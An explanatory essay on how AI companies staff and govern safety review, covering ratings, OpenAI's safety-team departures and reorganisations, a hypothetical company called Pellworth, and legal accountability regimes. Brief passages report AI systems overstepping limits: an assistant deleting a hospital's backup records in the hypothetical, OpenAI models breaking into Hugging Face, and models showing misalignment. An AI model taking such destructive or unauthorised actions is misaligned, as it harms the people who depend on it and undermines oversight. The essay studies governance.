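The most useful disagreement is between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which read the same rules for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee and 50% for the committee's power to challenge management. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. A reader who saw only the 90% would think the group much stronger than it is.

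Agreement between the two ratings means less than it seems to, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C was a consensus or an average of an A and an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades are averaged opinions, not the results of an audit. It also mentions an April 2026 UC Berkeley assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which found varying results and called for better documentation.

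The ratings help outsiders find out what a company has failed to promise, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular team of testers did a thorough job.

### Seven questions for Pellworth

Suppose Pellworth reorganises after the May launch. It appoints a chief risk officer, who sets the testers' pay, signs the risk report and meets the board's risk committee every month without the chief executive. One employee becomes the internal auditor, and the committee must consent in writing before any release. If Pellworth published all this, SaferAI would probably give it a higher governance score than it gives most of the 12 companies.

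In November a bank that wants to buy the assistant sends Pellworth seven questions about its latest release.

| Question | What Pellworth's brochure says | What its records show |
|---|---|---|
| What serious flaws have the current testers found? | "Six expert testers, four with doctorates" | One trick, in May; the tester who found it now works in product |
| How many working days did they have with the version on sale? | "Full testing before every release" | Eight |
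| Who decides when the tests can use the computers? | "A dedicated safety budget" | The head of research |
| How many transcripts did people read, and how did they choose them? | "Every result checked" | 120, all flagged by an AI grader |
| What does the risk officer's bonus depend on? | "Pay set by the board" | Half of it on sales |
| What did reviewers object to, and who replied? | "A culture of open challenge" | No record; testers raise concerns in a chat that deletes messages after 30 days |
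| Which releases did the reviewers stop or delay? | "An independent veto" | None of two |

Nobody at Pellworth has lied. The budget exists, the board sets the pay, and an AI grader checked every result. But the testers had less than half the time the Code suggests, and they spent part of it waiting for computers that the head of research was using to train the next model. The risk officer's two-page report said that testing had found no serious problems, and the committee consented after reading it.

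Some answers are more damaging than others. Two releases without a delay prove almost nothing. The bonus is a bad idea, but the risk officer may still be honest. The eight days and the 120 transcripts are worse, because even brave and honest reviewers can't object to a flaw they had no chance to find.

The bank can get these answers because Pellworth wants its money, and a regulator can demand them. A member of the public would see only the brochure. If the bank could ask only one question, the best would be the number of working days, because Pellworth can look it up in a few minutes and can't make eight days sound better than it is.

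## What do departures and reorganisations of safety teams show?

Departures and reorganisations are among the few facts about safety reviewers that reach outsiders, usually through a news report or the leaver's own post. The public can't find out how many days Pellworth's testers had, for example, but would probably hear if its head of safety quit. There has been a lot of such news about OpenAI since 2023.

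### Three teams that OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

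Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team almost immediately. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare). Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised.

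In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people at the company working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024).

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for human-level AI, resigned, and the company broke up his AGI Readiness team. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, the team's economists went to the new chief economist and the rest to other teams. Brundage wrote that no leading AI company was ready for human-level AI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have difficulties over research.

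A third team, Mission Alignment, began in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Of the three teams OpenAI closed, Superalignment did long-term research, AGI Readiness mostly gave advice, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission. The people who tested models before release worked elsewhere in the company, and the changes did not affect them until July 2026. The three closures were therefore not three cuts to safety review, although people often list them together as if they were.

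### The July 2026 merger

On 10 July Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, quotes a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to a newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

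Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work had included tests for dangerous abilities. Stan also counted the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Pellworth had a similar structure in May, when its head of safety reported to the head of research.

Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. He told Wired that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is the usual argument for keeping reviewers close to researchers, and it is a good one for testing. But shorter release cycles also put more pressure on reviewers to approve a doubtful model, and a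 boss who shares responsibility for research doesn't relieve that pressure. In the same week OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed more worrying behaviour than earlier models.

The Financial Times soon reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams now handled subjects such as biology and hacking, so the dispute was partly about whether this still counted as a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

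The Next Web raised the concern that no single team now had a complete view of safety. If the people responsible for each subject all report to Jain, as OpenAI says, at least one person has that view. She also needs enough time and authority to use what they tell her, and outsiders can't see whether she has them.

On 7 August, about a week after the reported closure, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the critical level of hacking ability and required monitoring for every use of the model with tools. So OpenAI was still assessing dangerous abilities after the merger, and it acted on the result. That doesn't show that the merger helped, because OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, and a company with almost any structure would have slowed down after that.

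### Does the merged post fit the EU's Code?

A large company is presumed to follow this part of the Code of Practice only if the top executive who monitors risk does not also run research. Glaese's title covers both, so OpenAI doesn't meet that condition if she is the executive responsible for monitoring risk.

OpenAI has not said publicly that Glaese is responsible for support and monitoring. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written before the merger, mentions legal and compliance reviews of the risk function but names no executive for support and monitoring. OpenAI does list a chief compliance officer and a general counsel among those who may propose changes to the document. Either could monitor risk without running research, and OpenAI may have given one of them the job. The Code also allows OpenAI to defend a different arrangement as suitable for its structure. Glaese's title therefore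 does not show that OpenAI has broken the Code.

The AI Office should know who the monitoring executive is, because signatories must send it an unredacted framework. The public may have to wait to find out. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework within 30 days, with the reasons for them, but the published version never named the executive, so replacing that person may not require a change to it. The people who may propose changes to the framework also include the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness. In July, an interim head of safety systems took over and the head of preparedness moved to other work.

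### David Robinson's complaint about culture

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He believes people at OpenAI are optimistic that they can fix problems as they appear, and that this approach will fail once AI systems act on their own. He compared such systems to ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock up hospitals.

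OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't address his complaint, because a company can keep adding safeguards and still leave its staff too little time to use them well.

Robinson's account deserves more weight than most because he was a leading author of the reports that accompany releases, and because a memo from Chen, the executive who reorganised the safety teams, confirms part of it. Both say that releases now come much faster, but they disagree about the remedy. Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that stop a single human error from causing a disaster, and thinks new laws won't be enough on their own. But power plants and airports are careful partly because regulators require backups and inspect them. The Columbia investigators likewise blamed NASA's culture, and they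 recommended changing who could grant waivers. A rule that gives testers 20 days would also change a company's culture if the company kept to it.

### Departures from Anthropic and xAI

Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic has hired several former OpenAI employees, but critics have also left Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, posted a resignation letter in February 2026 that the blog Future Humanism (2026) compared to a warning flare. In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the risk of human extinction. Two current employees replied that they agreed, and Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had argued that its commitment to safety was unchanged and that its guardrails prevented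 the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Coxon's warning was mostly about where AI is heading. A researcher can think Anthropic reviews its models as well as any other company does and still not want to help build them, so a resignation over AI's direction is weak evidence about the quality of those reviews.

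Two xAI co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in February 2026, and at least five other employees announced their departures that week. Future Humanism included these departures in an account of safety staff giving up, but a co-founder's exit is evidence about safety review only if that person took part in it. Experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A company without a safety team has no safety staff to lose, so a ranking by safety departures would favour companies that have no such team.

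### Other reasons why people leave

After Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, Lawfare suggested the best explanation was that the company was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". Leike had said much the same, but people also leave for other reasons.

Ordinary turnover can account for several departures from a safety team, even if nothing is wrong. If each of Pellworth's 14 safety staff has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, at least one will leave in about nine years out of ten, and four or more will leave in about one year in seven. The same rate can't easily explain Kokotajlo's estimate. In a team of 30, four or five people would leave in an average year, and the chance of losing 14 would be less than one in 10,000. But these figures assume that each person decides independently. One departure can prompt others, and OpenAI's staff had just been through the dismissal and return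 of their chief executive.

It is fairer to compare safety departures with departures across the whole company. The Next Web reported that Business Insider had counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026. They included a longtime chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer, whose exit nobody took as a sign that OpenAI cared less about revenue. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who considered the departures a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some of them, but a company preparing to sell shares would also like investors to believe it. Axios listed the heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist among those who left, along with Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Without knowing the size of each group, we can't tell from a count like this whether reviewers left at a higher rate than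 salespeople.

Some of those who left had attractive offers or plans. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found a company, and Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion within months. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic. People can easily have both an offer and a safety concern, because a researcher who is unhappy about safety at one company will be more willing to listen to a recruiter from another.

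To outsiders, moving reviewers into product teams can also look like a cut. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023, but OpenAI found other jobs for the seven people in Mission Alignment. Reassignment is better for the staff, but whether it preserves their work depends on what they do next. The Pellworth tester who found the trick in May still works at the company, but in product, and no longer does any testing.

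### Who speaks in public

Most people who change jobs don't publicly explain why. Suppose ten safety staff leave a company, three of them because they think it has become careless. If two of those three speak publicly and only one of the other seven does, two of the three public explanations will be about carelessness. A reader would think that two-thirds of the leavers were worried about safety, when the true share was 30%.

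The staff who remain are also quieter than the critics who leave. In 2024 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that many people still wanted to work at OpenAI. But how employees feel overall is poor evidence about reviewers, because most employees never see a test result.

People who leave without publicly criticising a company may also be worried about safety. Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), although he was reportedly a driving force behind Altman's dismissal in 2023. Others may keep quiet because they own shares or want a reference. Public accounts could therefore overstate or understate the level of concern, and outsiders cannot tell which. People who stay also express concern. Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI's unreleased models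 showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported.

Arrivals get less attention than departures and are just as hard to interpret. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 to serve on its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism, and that he didn't think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

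### What would separate the explanations

The reasons people give for leaving are most useful when they include something others can check. "Struggling for compute" is a claim about how much compute a team had, and "too little room for care" can also be measured if somebody counts the days allowed for careful work. The table shows what an outsider would expect to find if each explanation were true.

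| What to count | Turnover or better offers | Reviewers moved into product teams | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who review models, across the whole company | Falls, then recovers | Stays level while the central team shrinks | Falls and stays down |
| Vacant posts | Filled within months | Replaced by named posts in product teams | Left empty, or added to someone's existing job |
| Reviewers' rate of leaving | Similar to other departments | Similar to other departments | Higher than in other departments |
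| Testers' working days per release | Little change after a short dip | Level or higher | Falls |
| Problems found before release rather than after | Little change | More found early | More found by customers |

No single row of the table is enough, because more than one can apply at once. Weaker review can lead people to accept better offers, and a company may integrate its reviewers into other teams while giving them too little time for reviews.

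Counting staff and departures can miss a large change in how much testing a company does. Pellworth had six testers before the May launch and has six now, because it replaced the one who moved to product. But the capability tests took 15 working days in the spring, and the testers had only eight for the latest release, so the effort spent on each release fell by almost half, from 90 person-days to 48.

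AI companies make too few releases for outsiders to judge a reorganisation by how often reviewers delay them, even though delays seem like the most direct evidence. Suppose a company's reviewers delayed one release in five before a reorganisation and one in ten after it. An outsider would need about 200 releases from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No AI company will make that many releases before its next reorganisation.

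By these measures, the evidence about OpenAI is limited. The company filled Heidecke's post immediately, though on an interim basis, and in August its spokesperson called Jain simply "our head of safety". Its most notable pauses came after the merger. The evidence for concern includes shorter release cycles, which Chen admits, and testimony from a former employee who worked on 12 releases. OpenAI hasn't published how many reviewers it has or how much time they get, so an outsider can reasonably worry about the merger but can't show that it weakened safety review.

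Outside assessors may soon be able to find out how the staffing of safety reviews at OpenAI has changed. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could ask for the number of reviewers each month since 2023, the working days they had for each release and the dates when posts became vacant. OpenAI could let them publish this information without revealing anything about how its models work.

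## Who answers when a release causes harm?

Records of staffing and testing time become evidence once a release has caused harm. In December, Pellworth's assistant is freeing disk space for a hospital when it deletes the backup copies of nine days of patient records. A few hours later, a fault destroys the originals. Pellworth's testers had eight working days to check this version. One of their transcripts contained the same mistake, but nobody read it because the AI grader had not flagged it.

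### Everyone can point to someone else

When the hospital asks who was responsible, it gets these answers, and all of them are true.

| Who | Answer |
|---|---|
| Testers | "We had eight days, and we read every transcript the grader flagged." |
| Head of research | "I needed the computers to train the next model. Testing isn't my job." |
| Chief risk officer | "I reported that testing had found no serious problems, and it hadn't." |
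| Risk committee | "We consented because the report gave us no reason to refuse." |
| Chief executive | "I approved it after the risk officer and the committee had agreed." |
| Head of product | "I sold what the company had approved." |

Pellworth could also blame the hospital, which had given the assistant permission to delete files. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), published by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concludes that developers and the organisations that deploy their systems should both be accountable, since each controls part of the risk. That is fair, but it adds another party that could be held responsible.

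The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains why the two obvious responses are unfair. Punishing individuals may hurt people who could not have prevented the harm. Punishing only the organisation treats the tester and the chief executive as equally guilty or equally innocent.

Thompson also thinks many of the usual excuses are weaker than they sound. People are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. "Someone else would have approved it anyway" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely.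 Such mistakes are likely when people have strong reasons to finish quickly. By this standard, Pellworth's chief executive can't plead ignorance of the deleted backups without explaining why nobody at the top asked how long the tests had taken.

No individual's fault at Pellworth was as serious as the resulting harm. Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults.

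### Naming someone beforehand

A company can reduce the problem by naming the accountable person before anything goes wrong. Someone who has agreed in advance to make the decision has a reason to ask awkward questions before the release, and cannot later claim that someone else decided. Colleagues also know whom to warn, and investigators know where to start.

Naming the approver would not have saved the hospital's records, though. The chief executive approved the release openly, but nobody had the job of making sure that the testers had enough time. To address this kind of gap, Thompson would name overseers who monitor how the organisation works and fix defects or recommend changes. In his view, overseers who neglect that job are to blame even when many other people contributed to the disaster. He wants them to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two conflict, because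 people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. He also concedes the irony that his solution adds to the number of people involved.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Since 2016, the UK has required financial firms to name in advance the people responsible for each senior role. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* explains that confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, and that the regime was meant to reduce harm by making individuals accountable. A firm normally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a listed senior post, and a "statement of responsibilities" records what that person is in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

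The case most like an AI release is the bank TSB's move to a new computer platform. TSB moved its customers over a weekend in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurance of readiness without checking it well enough. Regulators also fined the bank £48.65 million but did not fine its chief executive.

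Such penalties are rare. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's main conduct regulator for finance, opened 34 investigations under the regime in that time and completed one successful action. That action was against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that Staley received another fine in 2025 for failing to deal openly with the FCA. Both fines were for his own conduct rather than for failing to oversee part of the bank.

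The FCA has been more active lately, opening cases against 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025. The law firm Ashurst found that seven of them were senior managers, including three chief executives. But the financial crime news service AML Intelligence reports that cases solely against individuals made up less than 1% of new matters in the latest figures, which run to March 2026. Both figures can be correct if the FCA usually investigates individuals alongside firms.

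A small chance of a fine is a weak deterrent. Suppose hurrying a release would earn an executive a £50,000 bonus and raise the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. If regulators fine one responsible executive in ten, and the fine is as large as Abarca's, the expected cost to the executive is about £82. A ruined career would cost far more, and fear of that probably provides most of the deterrence. The record can't show how well it works, because the small number of sanctions could mean either that managers have become more careful or that regulators seldom pursue them.

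The government is now loosening the regime. It and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden, and the FCA and PRA made a first round of changes in 2026. A bill introduced in May would let regulators accept notification of some appointments instead of approving them beforehand. It would also take the requirement for statements of responsibilities out of the law and leave it to the regulators' rules. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House of Lords in July and might become law by the end of the year. Managers appointed by notification would have the same duties as the others. The statements matter more than prior approval for the problem of many hands, because they record who was in charge of what, and the regulators would be unwise to drop them.

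### How British regulators apply the regime to AI

The regulators considered creating a separate responsibility for AI and decided against it. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that the manager in charge of retail lending also answers for the AI used in it, whether or not anyone has updated the job description. This avoids the common mistake of appointing a head of AI whom everyone else can blame.

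What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when a system acts largely on its own. The Mills Review examined AI in retail finance for the FCA and was published in July 2026. None of the responses it received argued for changing the accountability model, and Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the review did not propose a special rulebook for AI. But according to Simmons & Simmons, the review warned that managers may struggle to prove they had meaningful control where people only monitor a system. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider it inadequate to have a person check individual outputs and want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process.

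The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). Managers therefore know that they will be held accountable for AI, but they do not yet know what the FCA would consider adequate.

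The regime covers people at financial firms, so it doesn't apply to Pellworth's executives. If the assistant harmed a British bank's customers, the bank's own manager would have to explain why the bank had bought it. That gives a bank a good reason to ask Pellworth how many days its testers had to test the assistant.

### FTC orders that name executives

American regulators usually name responsible individuals after harm has occurred. The FTC can hold an executive personally liable for a company's unfair or deceptive practices if the executive took part in them or had the authority to control them. Senior executives are the most likely to have that authority.

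The FTC used this power against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company that had exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The agency's complaint also named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, who had hired senior executives for other functions but none for security. The order, which became final in January 2023, applies to Rellas at other companies for ten years. If he becomes chief executive of a business that holds data on more than 25,000 people, for example, he has to make sure it has a security programme.

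Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming Rellas because she thought the FTC was substituting its judgement about a company's priorities for that of management. But the FTC alleged that Rellas had put no senior person in charge of security for years, even after an earlier incident. That allegation goes beyond how he ranked security among the many risks a chief executive has to weigh.

In its 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify every quarter that its privacy programme complied with the FTC's order. A false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. Facebook also had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board could remove. Two commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did not hold Zuckerberg responsible for what had already happened.

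Certification makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later, because they have to ask subordinates for evidence before signing. It can also become a routine in which each subordinate signs a form for their own manager. In 2023, when the FTC accused Facebook's parent company of breaking the order, it did not accuse Zuckerberg of a false certification.

### What Delaware expects of directors and officers

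Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's central risks. The duty dates from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied it to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about such problems. The court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

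Two years later a similar suit against Boeing's directors, over two crashes of its 737 MAX, survived a motion to dismiss. It settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In 2023 a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that officers have an oversight duty too. They must watch for problems in their own area and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board.

These suits are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Pellworth's directors would probably be safe because their risk committee meets every month and receives reports, even though the last report was two pages long. The risk officer may be more exposed if the shareholders can show that the officer knew eight days was too short and deliberately kept this from the committee. Any damages would normally go to the company, so the hospital would have to bring its own claim.

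### The security chiefs at Uber and SolarWinds

Like safety reviewers, security chiefs look for weaknesses in products that other people want to ship, and they seldom control the budget or the schedule. In two well-known cases, American authorities took legal action against the security chief but not the chief executive.

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating the company over an earlier data breach. According to Judge McKeown (2025) in *USA v. Sullivan*, hackers downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers in October 2016. Sullivan and his colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as research. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell the general counsel or the FTC. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan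 falsely told him that the hackers had taken no data.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and concealing a felony. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. Sullivan received three years' probation in 2023 (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the conviction stands (US Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

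The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach from investigators, not of failing to prevent one, so the case is a narrower warning to anyone who takes the job than people in the security business often suggest. A reviewer who reports honestly has little to fear from it. The case also shows that the person who handles a problem can stand trial alone, even when the chief executive knew some of the facts.

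The SolarWinds case is more worrying for honest reviewers. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, but not its chief executive. It accused the company and Brown of misleading investors about the company's security. Part of its evidence came from Brown's own internal warnings, which described much weaker security than the statement on the company's website did.

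In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the claims over the website statement survived, including those against Brown, because he had allegedly promoted it. The judge found the other public statements from before the attack too vague to count as fraud. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, and it cannot bring the same claims again. Brown had been a defendant for two years and was never found liable. The SEC wrote that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case (SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025)).

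The staff who write an AI company's system cards are in a similar position. They know about the doubts their colleagues raised, and the public document they write describes the model as safe enough to release.

### Objections to naming one person

Critics worry that a company will choose its scapegoat in advance. Pellworth could make the risk officer accountable for "the safety of all releases", then dismiss that officer after the hospital's loss and change nothing else. The danger is greatest when the named person has no veto, like Pellworth's head of safety in May, because they answer for a decision that somebody else made. Abarca, by contrast, ran the programme for which the PRA fined him.

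The best reply is to match what people answer for with what they can control. At Pellworth, that could look like this:

| Person | Answers for | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Honest tests and accurate results | Access to the model and a route to the board |
| Chief risk officer | A complete report, including what nobody tested | Control of testing time and computers |
| Chief executive | The decision to release | Final approval |
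| Risk committee | Its consent, and how the review is organised | A veto, and information from outside management |

Under this arrangement, the risk officer would have to answer for leaving the eight days out of the report. The risk officer also could not blame the shortage on the head of research, who could no longer take the testers' computers.

Another objection is that people who fear punishment will write documents to protect themselves. British firms have seen something like this with the certification part of their regime, which covers staff below the senior managers. Several of the 58 responses to the government's consultation described the annual certificate as a formality. Firms with many certified staff reported thousands of individual assessments a year. At an AI company, a nervous reviewer might list 200 possible dangers to avoid being blamed for an omission, and the approver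 would miss the three that mattered.

A short record of serious objections, like the one the bank asked Pellworth for, is harder to pad and also protects the reviewer. If Pellworth's launch in May had gone wrong, the head of safety could have produced the request for two more weeks. Brown's case shows the limit of this protection, since a written warning can be used against its author if they later endorse a more cheerful public statement. Reviewers should therefore be able to refuse to sign a system card they think is misleading.

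Good candidates may also turn the job down, or ask for so much money that only large companies can afford them. This seems likely, especially for a post with more blame than power, but it is hard to measure because refusals are rarely recorded. Insurance and a promise to pay legal costs can make the post more attractive. Directors' and officers' policies sometimes exclude employees who are not formally officers, so a head of safety should check the policy before accepting. But if insurance pays for everything, the named person loses the incentive that naming was supposed to create. British rules sensibly forbid insurance against the FCA's fines but allow it for legal costs.

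### Protection for people who report concerns

A named approver can act only on problems that somebody reports. California's SB 53 protects employees who report problems at developers of very large models, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

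The company may not punish these employees for reporting or make them sign contracts that prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This protection is strong but covers only a small group. A salesperson who overheard something alarming, for example, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

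The hospital case shows another gap in SB 53's protections. A tester at a large developer who complained of having only eight days for a review might not be protected unless the company had promised more time in its published framework. The complaint would describe a weak review, not a specific danger, and deleted backups fall far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law counts as catastrophic.

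In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as staff. People can report inside the company or directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. They can also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The employer has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report.

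The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, so it would not clearly cover a tester worried about a lawful but reckless release. But the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is so broad that many such worries at the largest developers would also concern a possible breach.

### Has anyone at an AI company been punished?

No regulator or court seems to have sanctioned anyone at an AI developer over a safety review. The FTC has acted against individuals who used claims about AI to sell fraudulent money-making schemes, but those cases did not concern model testing. The penalties in California's and New York's AI laws apply to companies.

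Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman could change this. If the state proved that Altman received safety warnings and suppressed them, a court would have to decide how far a chief executive is personally responsible for a release. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, made a similar claim against OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Both lawsuits target the person who set the schedule, unlike the cases against Sullivan and Brown.

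The FTC's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could also end in orders that name executives. An order like Drizly's could require an executive to set up a safety review at any future employer. One like Facebook's could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the company had followed its release process. But the FTC may settle with the companies alone, as it often does.

If an AI company sold shares to the public, investors could also sue over misleading safety claims, even if the SEC chose not to, and could name the employees who wrote or promoted those claims. A reviewer who privately doubts claims in the published system card would have good reason to get the card corrected first.
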